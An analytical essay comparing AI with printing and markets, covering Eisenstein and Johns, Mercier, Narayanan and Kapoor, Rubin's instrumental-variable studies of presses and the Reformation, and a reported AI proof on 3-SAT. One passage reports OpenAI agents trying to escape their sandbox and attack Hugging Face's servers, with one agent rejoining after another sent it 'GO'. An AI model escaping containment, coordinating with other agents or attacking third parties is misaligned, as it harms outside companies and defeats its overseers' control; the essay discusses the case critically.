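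### The institutions that people built in response

Farrell and colleagues argue that editors, peer review and libel law tempered the effects of print, and that election law, deposit insurance and regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did the same for democracies and markets. These institutions worked unevenly and needed continual revision, and they arose only because people inside and outside the industries worked for a long time to create them. Farrell and colleagues therefore do not assume that AI will turn out well just because print and markets eventually did.

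Deposit insurance shows how much difference such an institution can make. A depositor joins a bank run because she expects others to join and fears for her savings. Once the state guarantees her deposit, she has little reason to care what the others do. But Americans lived through bank runs for generations before Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933. The paper's list includes only remedies that people eventually won, so we cannot tell from it how long a society will wait for the next one, or whether it will come at all.

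People need to know what is happening to them before they can campaign about it. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to have the same trouble explaining the harm as the Chicago farmers did. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, traces the social sciences to similar confusion during the Industrial Revolution, when the journalist Henry Mayhew calculated that hundreds of Londoners lived by gathering things like bones, rags and cigar ends. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans worry that AI companies now pay for much of this kind of research while the US government cuts its own support. They think the companies would rather smooth the transition to AI than question it.

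### The 3-SAT algorithm and the claim that models are not agents

For Farrell and colleagues, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. In March 2025 they thought AI systems were very far from this, and that more data and computing power would not turn language models into agents. They allowed that some future artificial system might become one. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

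By then the evidence from mathematics had begun to change. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He praised the advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A much bigger result, on a problem called 3-SAT, followed in October.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition lists three yes-or-no statements, or their opposites, at least one of which must be true. With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ combinations to try, so 100 statements give about $10^{30}$. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time, for some fixed $c$ above zero. If $c$ were 0.1, every ten extra statements would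 double the minimum time. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers used the hypothesis to derive that many other problems are hard.

The hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time). As $n$ grows, the exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes a vanishingly small fraction of $n$, so no fixed $c$ works. Anthropic's researchers then helped Claude improve the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model at OpenAI, a competitor, reached a similar result independently. Fortnow notes that the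 method gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. For anyone who wants to understand the result, he recommends a simpler follow-up proof by the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell, so this is not the knowledge without understanding that Kissinger and his co-authors feared.

A summary of the existing literature would have led readers away from this algorithm, because so much of it used the hypothesis as a working assumption. The result is also hard to reconcile with the May essay's remark that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they keep reasoning.

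Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, reply that AI is neither a parrot nor a god. They borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, which is the knowledge people have stored up in writing. A mathematician with an intuition can draw on this store to combine insights that other people left in distant parts of it. They also use Albert Lord's study of illiterate Yugoslav bards, who sang epics lasting many hours by recombining stock heroes, fights and phrases at each performance rather than memorising them. They argue that a language model compresses the whole written store into patterns that it can recombine in much the same way. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains how a model becomes an agent. Developers connect it to a harness, an ordinary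 program that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. For example, the model proposes a proof, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again if it is rejected.

This is a plausible account of how such proofs come about, and the 92 references in Anthropic's paper fit it. But it undermines the claim that models *only* reorganise what people have written. If a brilliant mathematician reaches new ideas by combining old ones, a model may do so too. The claim is false of the 3-SAT algorithm if it means that nothing new comes out, and if it means only that new ideas are built from old ones, it is as true of most mathematicians as it is of Claude. The authors' 2025 objection that models have no conception of truth also matters less when a proof-checker catches the models' mistakes.

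But few other fields have such a checker. Anthropic describes how Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work, and it found a new lower bound. The failed ideas used little more than computing time. A benefits office that tried 650 wrong ways of assessing disabled applicants would harm people with each one, and no program could check which way was right. The warning about unusual cases therefore still applies to government, even though models have produced new mathematics.

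These systems meet most of the authors' own tests for an agent, at least inside a computer. They act, see what happens and revise their ideas. It is less clear whether they set their own goals. In the Riemann work, a staff member who was not a mathematician chose the task and then mostly sent encouragement, while Claude chose the mathematics. Shalizi and Farrell discuss a more troubling case, in which OpenAI agents tried to escape their sandbox, a closed test environment, and overwhelm the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had apparently paused after realising what it was part of, but rejoined when another sent it "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

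Shalizi and Farrell explain this as role-play. The training text contains every kind of story, and a message can move an agent from one kind to another. They may well be right about the cause, and the idea can be tested, because training on different stories should then produce different conduct. But whether the agent has goals or is playing a character who has them makes little difference to a company whose servers it is attacking.

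### What remains if models are agents

A bureaucracy is a social technology even though it is made up of human agents. Calling AI an agent is therefore compatible with calling it a social technology, and much of the argument holds even if AI agents keep improving. An AI agent that decides on loans still works from a summary of each applicant, and what the summary omits can hurt her. The people who control the categories may still profit from them, as the elevator owners did. Any protection for the applicant will still depend on somebody campaigning for it.

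The advice to stop talking about agents no longer holds. Farrell and colleagues wrote that stories about superintelligent agents distract from the real problems, but agents that attack a company's servers are now among those problems. The history of print offers little help with them. Libel law restrains publishers because a court can make them pay for what they chose to print, but the attack on Hugging Face may have happened without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. A closer precedent may be the rule that employers are liable for harm their staff do in the course of their work, even if the employer never ordered it.

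## The argument that people and institutions decide what a medium does

Farrell and colleagues credit editors, peer review and libel law with tempering the effects of print. The historian Adrian Johns gives people a much larger role. He argues that readers, printers and scholars had to make printed books trustworthy before anyone could build a science on them. If language models are similar, nobody can predict their effects on shared stories and institutions by studying the models alone.

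Johns was arguing against a tradition that owes much to two Canadians, Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan. Around 1950 Innis, an economic historian, argued that every medium has a "bias". Stone and clay last for centuries but are hard to move, so they suit priests who want to hand down a doctrine unchanged. Papyrus and paper are light, so they suit rulers who send orders across an empire. McLuhan, a professor of English who admired Innis, went further in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), arguing that print had changed how Europeans perceive and think. He later coined the slogan "the medium is the message", meaning that a medium changes people more than its content does. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* cites the slogan as a famous example of determinism.

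### Eisenstein on what printing changed

Elizabeth Eisenstein, an American historian of the French Revolution, found McLuhan stimulating but unreliable. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968), she complained that he had deliberately jumbled his data. She looked for a sounder account of what printing had changed but could not find even a long article, so she spent about fifteen years writing her own, the two-volume *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (Eisenstein, 1979).

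Her argument starts with quantity. A hard-working copyist produced about two books a year. According to figures Eisenstein cites, 268 printers in Venice produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or roughly 370 a year each. One printer produced as much as some 185 copyists, although he probably had help. The New York Review of Books mentions a Latin translation of Plato printed in 1,025 copies in 1484, which would have taken one copyist about five centuries.

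Historians usually say that printing spread books more widely. Eisenstein adds that it also brought different books together on one shelf. A scholar who had once travelled from library to library could now compare books at home. He might notice that two authorities contradicted each other, or combine ideas that specialists had kept apart. Even bad books helped, because printers who reissued old, inconsistent world maps gave readers a reason to sort out the confusion.

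Printing also gave readers in different cities nearly the same page. Eisenstein admits that early editions varied and were full of mistakes, but she points to the lists of errata that printers began to issue. Erasmus could tell readers across Europe which word to correct on which page, which Jerome could not do eleven centuries earlier because each manuscript had different errors in different places. Printers could also spread a mistake uniformly, as in 1631, when the "wicked Bible" left "not" out of the commandment against adultery.

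She gives most weight to preservation. Once a text existed in hundreds of identical copies, it was unlikely to be lost or to pick up errors through recopying, so each generation could improve on the last one's work. In a passage quoted by A Working Library, she calls typographical fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

Suppose, for illustration, that a scribe adds ten errors each time he copies a table of planetary positions. After ten successive copies, the table has 100 errors. A printer then reproduces all of them, but astronomers in Paris and Kraków can now check identical copies against the sky. If they report half the errors in each edition and the printer corrects them, the second edition has 50, the third 25 and the fourth about 12. Printers need not be more careful than scribes for this to happen, as long as they keep the text stable long enough for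 other people's corrections to accumulate.

Eisenstein thought that this helped to cause modern science, and that printing also helped to cause the Reformation. Printers served both sides of the religious quarrel. Gutenberg's workshop printed indulgences, the certificates of remission from punishment for sin that Luther later attacked, and printing let the church produce them in bulk. Protestants printed tracts, catechisms and Bibles. Eisenstein points out that the "common culture of Bible reading" was a by-product of printing, and that many educated Catholics never shared it. Her point about preservation also applies to heresy, because authorities had a far better chance of suppressing a few dozen manuscripts than a thousand copies already on sale in other princes' towns.

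Eisenstein is not a simple determinist. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes her as rejecting single-variable explanations and as saying only that printing "ought to be considered among the causes" of the Reformation and modern science. She would have liked to name the early printer, not the press, as her agent of change. She limits herself mostly to Latin-reading elites in western Europe, and she stresses that printing spread nonsense as well as learning. For example, a collection of mystical writings that scholars wrongly attributed to an ancient Egyptian sage went through fifteen editions before 1500.

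### Johns on why anyone trusted a book

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Johns argues that early printed books had little of the fixity that Eisenstein relied on. Piracy and plagiarism were common. A reader in seventeenth-century London often could not tell whether the author named on a book's title page had written it or approved of the text. Worden's *Pens and Heads* summarises Johns as arguing that, until at least the nineteenth century, printed books gave readers as many problems as manuscripts did.

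Piracy can keep the planetary table from improving. Suppose readers still catch half the errors each time, but every new edition is a hasty reprint that adds 50 more. A table that starts with 100 errors still has 100 after ten editions. The press is the same in both cases, and only the habits of the people who run it differ.

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe is an important example for both historians, and Eisenstein used him to illustrate fixity. According to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*, Johns describes how Tycho printed his observations in his own castle and had them delivered by hand to noblemen and universities. His text was reliable because he controlled every step from the manuscript to the reader, which few authors could afford to do. Johns concludes that "printing put to use in particular ways" preserves a text.

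Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes on Johns's book, describes how the Royal Society, England's new scientific academy, gave readers in the 1660s a reason to believe printed reports of experiments they had not seen. The society kept a register in which a fellow could record a discovery and its date, an idea it borrowed from the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. When someone sent in a book, the society asked one or two fellows to read it and report back, and the others trusted their judgment. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, published the *Philosophical Transactions*. These arrangements did not stop theft, and people routinely stole notes from the chemist Robert Boyle.

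Johns found another case in the history of printing itself. A Dutch history printed in 1588 included the claim that a man named Coster had invented printing in Haarlem and that a thief had stolen the secret. English writers built on the story. Richard Atkyns argued that an English king had paid to smuggle a Haarlem workman to Oxford, and that the press therefore belonged to the Crown. He relied on a manuscript that other scholars could not find. Much later, a French bookseller examined the Dutch author's own manuscript and found the Coster passage emphatically crossed out, a deletion the printer had ignored.

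This case is good evidence that readers could not take printed claims on trust. It is weaker evidence against fixity, since print preserved the passage for so long, and Eisenstein expected print to preserve errors as well as truths. The case does undermine her hope that corrections accumulate, because generations of antiquarians argued over Coster in print and mostly made matters worse.

Piracy also weakens some of Eisenstein's mechanisms and strengthens others. In a later essay, summarised in Whiki's *Siskin and Warner 2010*, Johns describes eighteenth-century printing as a local craft in which unauthorised reprinters passed books on from town to town. The more reprinters competed, the further an idea travelled. A pirate could therefore corrupt a text while bringing it to thousands of new readers. That might harm astronomy but greatly help a religious or political movement, whose followers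 need the gist of a message more than an exact text.

### The exchange of 2002

Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the American Historical Review in February 2002, in her *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* and his *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. They agreed on more than the quarrel's reputation suggests. In the extracts Williams gives, Eisenstein called Johns's work impressive in many respects. Johns accepted that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and said he wanted to supplement her book rather than replace it.

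Eisenstein and Johns still disagreed about dates. Eisenstein placed the printing revolution in the later fifteenth century, when printing shops opened in cities across Europe. She accused Johns of confusing it with the industrialisation of printing four hundred years later, and of treating the change from script to print as inconsequential. Johns thought that print acquired its familiar character slowly and through much conflict. He replied that her approach had shortcomings that would be hard to fix from within.

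Their underlying disagreement was about causes. Eisenstein began with what a press can do and looked for the results. Johns wanted to know why people came to treat those powers as natural, and he thought historians had to explain the failures of fixity along with its successes. Eisenstein reaffirmed her thesis in a 2005 edition of her shorter book. Johns (2006), reviewing a study by the Cambridge bibliographer David McKitterick, again described uniformity as something people had achieved. He praised McKitterick for showing how much variation early printing introduced, but admitted that his own side had yet to produce a synthesis to rival Eisenstein's.

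According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Worden is more cautious, noting that she argued it less insistently than Johns's criticisms imply. Anthony Grafton had already objected in 1980, according to Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, that she played down how stable a text could be before print.

Johns's evidence shows that printing presses alone were not enough to produce reliable knowledge, though they may still have contributed a lot. The fellows of the Royal Society could settle among themselves who had discovered what, but a reader in Leiden learned about it from a printed journal, which would have been useless without the fellows. Economists have since tried to measure how much difference a press made to the Reformation in towns that had one.

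Language models lack the property that Eisenstein and Johns argued over, because each user gets a separate answer. Readers in two cities have no common edition to compare, and there is no page for an erratum to refer to. A developer can correct the model, but a user who got a wrong answer last week will not hear of it. If reliable knowledge depends on people correcting a shared text, AI users will have to build something like the Royal Society's register in a medium less suited to it than the fellows had.

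### When competition leaves little choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years sees people argue about how to use a machine and often use it in unexpected ways. Someone who compares many societies over several centuries may find that these choices made little difference. Dafoe attributes this to economic and military competition. People can organise a technology however they like, but those who choose a much less powerful arrangement risk losing their customers or their independence.

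Japan's rulers controlled which ships their people could build, but only while no stronger navy came. In the 1630s the shoguns, the country's military rulers, banned the building of large ocean-going ships, and the ban lasted for more than two centuries. For most of that time, someone could have cited Japan as proof that a government decides which technologies its people use. The shoguns lifted the ban in 1853, the year an American squadron with steam-powered warships arrived near the capital.

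Competition can change an industry even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose that a tenth of a country's lending comes from banks that let AI decide on loans, and that lower costs let these banks grow by 30% a year while the others don't grow. The banks using AI will have more than half the market within nine years, even if every other banker keeps refusing to use it. If they grow by only 10% a year, it will take about 23 years. Harari relies on this kind of pressure in his forecast about banks, but it gives little support to his forecast about stories.

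Dafoe's argument about competition applies more to some institutions than to others. A court that insists on human judges does not lose its cases to a faster court, and a church may attract members because it refuses to automate. People can also change the terms of competition. A law that makes every bank employ a human to review refusals costs them all money, but it keeps careful banks from losing business to careless ones. Competing states have no common legislature to pass such laws, so Dafoe's argument is strongest for armies and for whatever else a government thinks its military power depends on.

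### Why people are hard to persuade

Several researchers doubt that AI will change people's beliefs as much as Harari fears. The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the most general reason. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) summarises his argument that communication could evolve only among sceptical listeners. If people believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Other great apes trust each other very little and communicate in very limited ways.

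Mercier uses the term "open vigilance" for how people decide what to believe. They check a claim against their existing beliefs, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and change their minds when the arguments are good enough. They change their minds readily about trivial matters and reluctantly about deeply held beliefs. According to the publisher's description of *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier treats wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in a system that mostly works, and rejects the idea that demagogues easily mislead the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that misinformation was barely a problem and was unlikely to become one soon.

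Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this argument to fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better made and tailored to each reader. They argued that more misinformation need not matter, because there was already far more than anyone could read and its consumers were mostly a minority who went looking for it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* reports their point that polish can hinder a propagandist who wants to seem authentic. They also argued that tailoring a message has little effect on most people because they don't pay attention to it.

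How many people notice a message matters a great deal, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of the ten million voters in an election notice a campaign's AI-written messages, and that 2% of those switch to its candidate. Each of these 10,000 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. Very few elections are close enough for that to change the result. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the elections of 2024 and found that the large effects predicted for AI had not happened, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

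The anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, in a review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests but disputes his further claim that deception is therefore rare and usually fails. A vigilant person can still lose an argument to someone who knows more, or obey a priest who is dangerous to contradict.

The other objection is that the sceptics were mainly discussing messages pushed at readers. People who ask a chatbot a question do pay attention to the answer, so the main reason for expecting personalised messages to fail does not apply. If 60% of the voters in the example asked a model for advice, and the same share of them, 2%, switched in the same direction, the margin would move by 2.4 percentage points. This is a risk rather than a forecast, because a model that answered evenly would not push everyone the same way.

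Mercier's theory also helps explain how a model could become influential. Under open vigilance, people accept good arguments and trust sources that have proved reliable. Someone who has had sound advice from a model about her boiler, her tax return and her son's rash will trust it somewhat by the time she asks about immigration. Extending that trust would be reasonable but could still be a mistake. The reassuring conclusions about AI date from 2023 to 2025 and concern weaker models than people use now, so they need checking against later trials in which people talked to a model.

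Mercier's argument also concerns what people believe, which matters less for institutions that depend on what people expect of each other. People who are good at resisting propaganda can still join a bank run, for example, because they expect others to withdraw their money.

### How slowly institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually even if the models improve quickly. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect its transformative effects to take decades. In a passage that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of.

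They reach this conclusion by separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, training a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Each stage can take much longer than the one before. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, also distinguishes early adoption from adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful.

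Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which took decades. A hospital or a court may have to change even more. Before it lets a model make decisions, it has to settle who is liable for mistakes, how a patient or defendant can appeal, and what to do with staff trained for another system. Someone, often a legislature, has to agree to each change.

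Individuals have adopted AI much faster than this account might suggest. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, 62% of people surveyed said they used generative AI at work or privately, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* About 55% of everyone surveyed said they used it every week, but only roughly 15% said they used it daily. Surveys about work disagree, with one showing use falling and others showing it rising towards 50%.

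Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that asking a chatbot for help with an email is early adoption, and that an office has not changed until it reorganises its work. The figures for daily use support this answer. They had also warned readers against judging by the news. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 model was disappointing, since a single product should not change anyone's view of the next few decades. By the same reasoning, one impressive model is not enough to refute their view.

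Their case is weaker on controlling AI. They wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers, and an agent can do that kind of damage before AI has spread through society. The distinction between invention and diffusion also works better for institutions than for stories. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, but a nurse can ask an AI on her phone a question and come to believe its answer without any committee's approval.

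Institutions can also adopt technology without deciding to. A benefits office may have no AI policy or budget and a strict rule that officials make every decision, while half its officials paste difficult cases into a chatbot and copy out the reply. An outsider reading the office's procedures would conclude that nothing had changed. If those officials each have forty cases to finish by Friday, their signatures may become as much a formality as the bank manager's, and claimants have no way to find out.

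## Printing, the Reformation and the witch trials in Europe

Eisenstein and Johns argued mainly from examples, such as Tycho Brahe's private press, and examples cannot show how much difference printing usually made. Economists and sociologists have since tried to measure that difference. They recorded which European towns had a press, how many printers worked there and what they published. Then they checked which towns became Protestant, grew quickly or tried people for witchcraft.

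The Reformation suits this method because many places decided separately whether to break with the Catholic Church. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated his theses against abuses in the Church. Over the next few decades the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union that covered much of central Europe, had to decide whether to leave it. A town that left changed its institutions as well as its beliefs. It generally ended priests' privileges and seized church property, and many towns passed new laws on schools and poor relief.

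Printers could have helped the Reformation by spreading Luther's writings. Jared Rubin (2012), in a draft of *Printing and Protestants*, reports that Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Even in cities, perhaps only 30% of people could read, but a typical pamphlet had about eight pages and suited reading aloud in public. Like the loudspeaker in the unpopular mayor example, a reading in a market square lets listeners see who else is listening. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright, printers usually reprinted pamphlets from nearby towns instead of importing them, which made Luther's writings cheaper in towns with a press.

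### Towns with a press and towns without one

The simplest comparison suggests that presses made no difference or even kept cities Catholic. In Rubin's data on 756 European cities, 29.8% of the 178 with a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35.1% of the 578 without one.

This comparison is misleading because printers chose where to settle. They preferred large towns, university towns and the seats of bishops, since the church was one of their best customers, and bishops had strong reasons to resist Luther. Whole countries also became Protestant or stayed Catholic regardless of which towns had presses. Italy and Spain, for example, had many presses and stayed Catholic. Rubin therefore adjusted for each city's size, region, university, bishop, political status and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the base of another leading reformer. After these adjustments, cities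 with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. But by 1530, when the new pamphlets should have mattered most, the difference was almost exactly zero.

A local press was neither sufficient nor necessary for a city to become Protestant. Cologne produced more editions than any other German-speaking city in the 1470s and 1480s but stayed Catholic, as did Mainz, where Gutenberg had invented the press. Bremen and Brunswick had no press in 1500 and became Protestant. Their citizens could still have read pamphlets printed elsewhere, so these cases don't show that the Reformation could have succeeded without printing.

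The adjusted figures could still be wrong, because nobody knows how literate each town was before it got a press. If literate towns attracted printers, the comparison would understate the effect of presses if those towns were also under stronger church influence, and overstate it if they were more open to new ideas.

### How distance from Mainz can stand in for an experiment

The ideal test would have assigned presses to cities at random. Rubin approximated this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a place gets a technology but affects the outcome in no other way. He used distance from Mainz. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and they kept the recipe for the metal in their type secret, so printing spread outward from the city. Rubin's figures imply that if one city was twice as far from Mainz as another, it was about 13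 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, other things being equal.

Some invented figures show how the method works. Suppose that 100 cities lie near Mainz and 100 lie far away, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Printers set up in 60 of the near cities and 30 of the far ones. Later, 50 of the near cities and 41 of the far ones turn Protestant. The near group has 30 more cities with presses and 9 more Protestant cities. If distance matters *only* because of presses, then the estimated effect of a press is

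(50% − 41%) / (60% − 30%) = 9/30 = 30 percentage points.

Printers' preference for literate towns no longer biases the estimate, as long as the towns near Mainz and those far from it were equally literate. But the estimate applies just to cities that got a press only because they were near Mainz. A city as large as Cologne would probably have attracted a printer at any distance.

Now suppose that being near Mainz also made a city 6 points more likely to turn Protestant for some unrelated reason, such as trade with towns that had already converted. Presses then explain only 3 of the 9 points, and the estimate falls to 3/30, or 10 points. A 6-point bias in the first comparison causes a 20-point error in the estimate because the method divides by the difference in presses. A smaller difference would magnify the bias even more.

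### What Rubin found

In the published version, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, concludes that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points likelier to be Protestant by 1600. His earlier drafts gave quite different headline figures. Rubin (January 2011) put the effect at 19 points, Rubin (June 2011) at 57.4 and the 2012 draft at 52.1. They were not measuring the same thing:

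| Version | Effect in percentage points | Protestant by | Cities treated as having access to a press | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, January 2011 | 19 | 1560 | Those with a press by 1500 | Holy Roman Empire, including Switzerland and the Netherlands |
| Rubin, June 2011 | 57.4 | 1600 | Those within 10 miles of a press by 1500 | Holy Roman Empire, more narrowly defined |
| Rubin, May 2012 | 52.1 | 1530 | Those with a press by 1500 | Parts of central and western Europe where cities differed in religion |
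| Rubin, 2014 | At least 29 | 1600 | Those with a press by 1500 | Europe |

The 2012 draft also gives estimates of 43.6 points for 1560 and 28.7 points for 1600, and the 1600 figure matches the published result. Rubin infers that early presses did the most to start the Reformation, and that politics, the spread of printing to other towns and the Catholic response mattered more later. The three estimates use different numbers of cities (200, 361 and 316), but he reports broadly similar results when he uses only the cities in the 1530 comparison.

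These estimates are far less precise than they look. The usual margin of error for 1600, calculated from the 2012 draft, runs from about 1 point to about 56. The January 2011 draft combined the two steps of the calculation differently, and when Rubin applied that method to the 2012 data, the estimate for 1600 became negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The result for 1530 also depends heavily on the instrument. A press raises the chance of conversion by half when the instrument is used, but otherwise seems to have had no effect by that date. Rubin's explanation, that church influence had hidden the effect, is plausible, but it holds only if distance from Mainz had no other connection with religion.

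### Can distance do this work?

The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that it probably can't. Her working paper covers both Rubin's instrument and a similar one, distance from Wittenberg, which other economists have used to study the effects of Protestantism. Using distance from Wittenberg assumes that Luther's ideas took time to travel. Yet printers as far away as Basel had published his writings by the end of 1517, and theologians in Rome were examining his theses by January 1518. Among 63 cities where printers published Luther by 1530, Zhao found that those closer to Wittenberg had not started earlier.

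Zhao then ran a placebo test on Davide Cantoni's 2012 finding that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant. She reran his calculation 25 times, each time replacing Wittenberg with another place, such as Karl Marx's birthplace or an arbitrary point in the Black Forest. In 24 of the 25 cases, she still found a statistically significant relationship. Being near Rome, the seat of the pope, was associated with German cities becoming Protestant, and the effect was over three times as strong as that of being near Wittenberg.

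This happens because neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in language, trade and politics. A map of almost anything will therefore show a pattern, and distance from almost any point will correlate with part of it. Zhao confirmed this with simulations in which an outcome depended only on distance from one random point. When she tested distance from a second random point, which had no influence on the outcome, she got a highly significant result more than 92% of the time.

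Most of her evidence concerns Wittenberg. On Mainz, she points out that printers were working in more than 120 European cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz should hardly have restricted who could have a press by 1500. Rubin's data suggest that it still did to some extent. But his instrument scores only about 14 on a test of how strongly it predicts the thing it stands in for. That meets an older standard of about 10 but falls short of a demanding recent standard she cites, which requires a score above 100.

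Rubin tried to rule out other explanations. He checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or was growing quickly, and he controlled for region and distance from Wittenberg. These checks make a large bias less likely, but even a small one could distort the estimate substantially. If doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of turning Protestant by just 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to printing, his estimate would be roughly 8 points too high. The claim that presses helped the Reformation is therefore more credible than the 29-point estimate of how much they helped.

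*A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (2021), a later article by Lars Boerner, Rubin and Battista Severgnini, does not provide independent support. It argues that towns with mechanical clocks adopted presses sooner because they already had skilled mechanics, and that presses then helped Protestantism to spread. The argument about clocks is a good account of why some towns were ready for printing, but Zhao lists the article among those that rely on distance from Mainz, so her objection also applies to its conclusion about religion.

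### Rival printers mattered more than a single press

Rubin's data don't distinguish a town with one printer from a town with five. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold counted the printing firms. They also used a statistical model of the texts' language to estimate how Protestant or Catholic the religious works were in a collection of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe.

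They found that each extra printing firm in a city just before the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content, after allowing for the city's size and its earlier output. The increase was largest between cities with one printer or none and cities with two or three. This suggests that a press with no local rival made much less difference, which is evidence against the idea that simply having a press changed a town.

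Town councils help explain this. Most were hostile to Luther at first, and they usually gave their official work to one printer, who had good reason not to offend the council. A second or third printer had no such contract to lose and needed something to sell. The official printers whom Dittmar and Seabold could identify were not among Luther's early supporters.

Open-minded towns may have attracted more printers and would have turned Protestant anyway. To address this possibility, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of master printers. *New media, competition and growth* (2015), a related paper by Dittmar, reports that a death usually hurt the printer's own firm but led new firms to enter the market, leaving the city with more competition and more books. Suppose two similar towns each have two printers who avoid competing, and one of the four dies in 1515. His town soon has three firms,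 while the other still has two. If his town then produces more Protestant pamphlets, its citizens' earlier opinions probably do not explain the difference, because they did not affect when he died.

This is a better instrument than distance because printers' deaths do not follow a geographic pattern, but it relies on a small number of cases. Only 55 of the more than 190 cities in the study had any printing before 1517, and the typical city among those 55 had two firms.

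Dittmar and Seabold also examined institutions directly, by recording which cities passed Reformation laws. These laws reorganised the church and poor relief and set up some of Europe's most ambitious early experiments in public schooling. In cities under a feudal lord, more competition among printers before 1517 strongly predicted that a city would pass them. The relationship was weak in free cities, which largely governed themselves, perhaps because citizens there had other ways to put pressure on their councils. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) again used printers' deaths and confirmed that cities with more Protestant printing were more likely to change their institutions.

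These results are consistent with Johns's view, because the same machine had different effects depending on who ran it and whom the printers relied on. But they also support Eisenstein's claim that printing was one of the causes. Rival printers could hardly have flooded a town with pamphlets copied by hand.

### Preachers, princes and censors

Luther's ideas also spread through personal ties. According to Rubin, the Reformation usually reached a city through a small group of educated priests and scholars, many of whom already had a pulpit. In 2020 he, Sascha Becker, Yuan Hsiao and Steven Pfaff traced Luther's letters, his visits and the home towns of students at Wittenberg. Cities with such ties to Luther were more likely to adopt Protestantism, and trade routes helped it spread further. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on printing. Preachers who had studied under Luther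 would know which pamphlets to read out, and those without such ties could use pamphlets as material for their sermons.

Princes had at least as much influence. Cantoni suggested that a ruler found it safer to become Protestant once his neighbours had, because they could help him fight the Catholic emperor and show him how to reorganise a church. He thought this explained why Protestantism spread outward from Saxony. Zhao doubts that Saxony was the centre, because its Protestant half was interlocked with a Catholic half whose rulers led the opposition to Luther, and several other territories converted at about the same time. Even if she is right, rulers could have copied their neighbours, whichever of them converted first.

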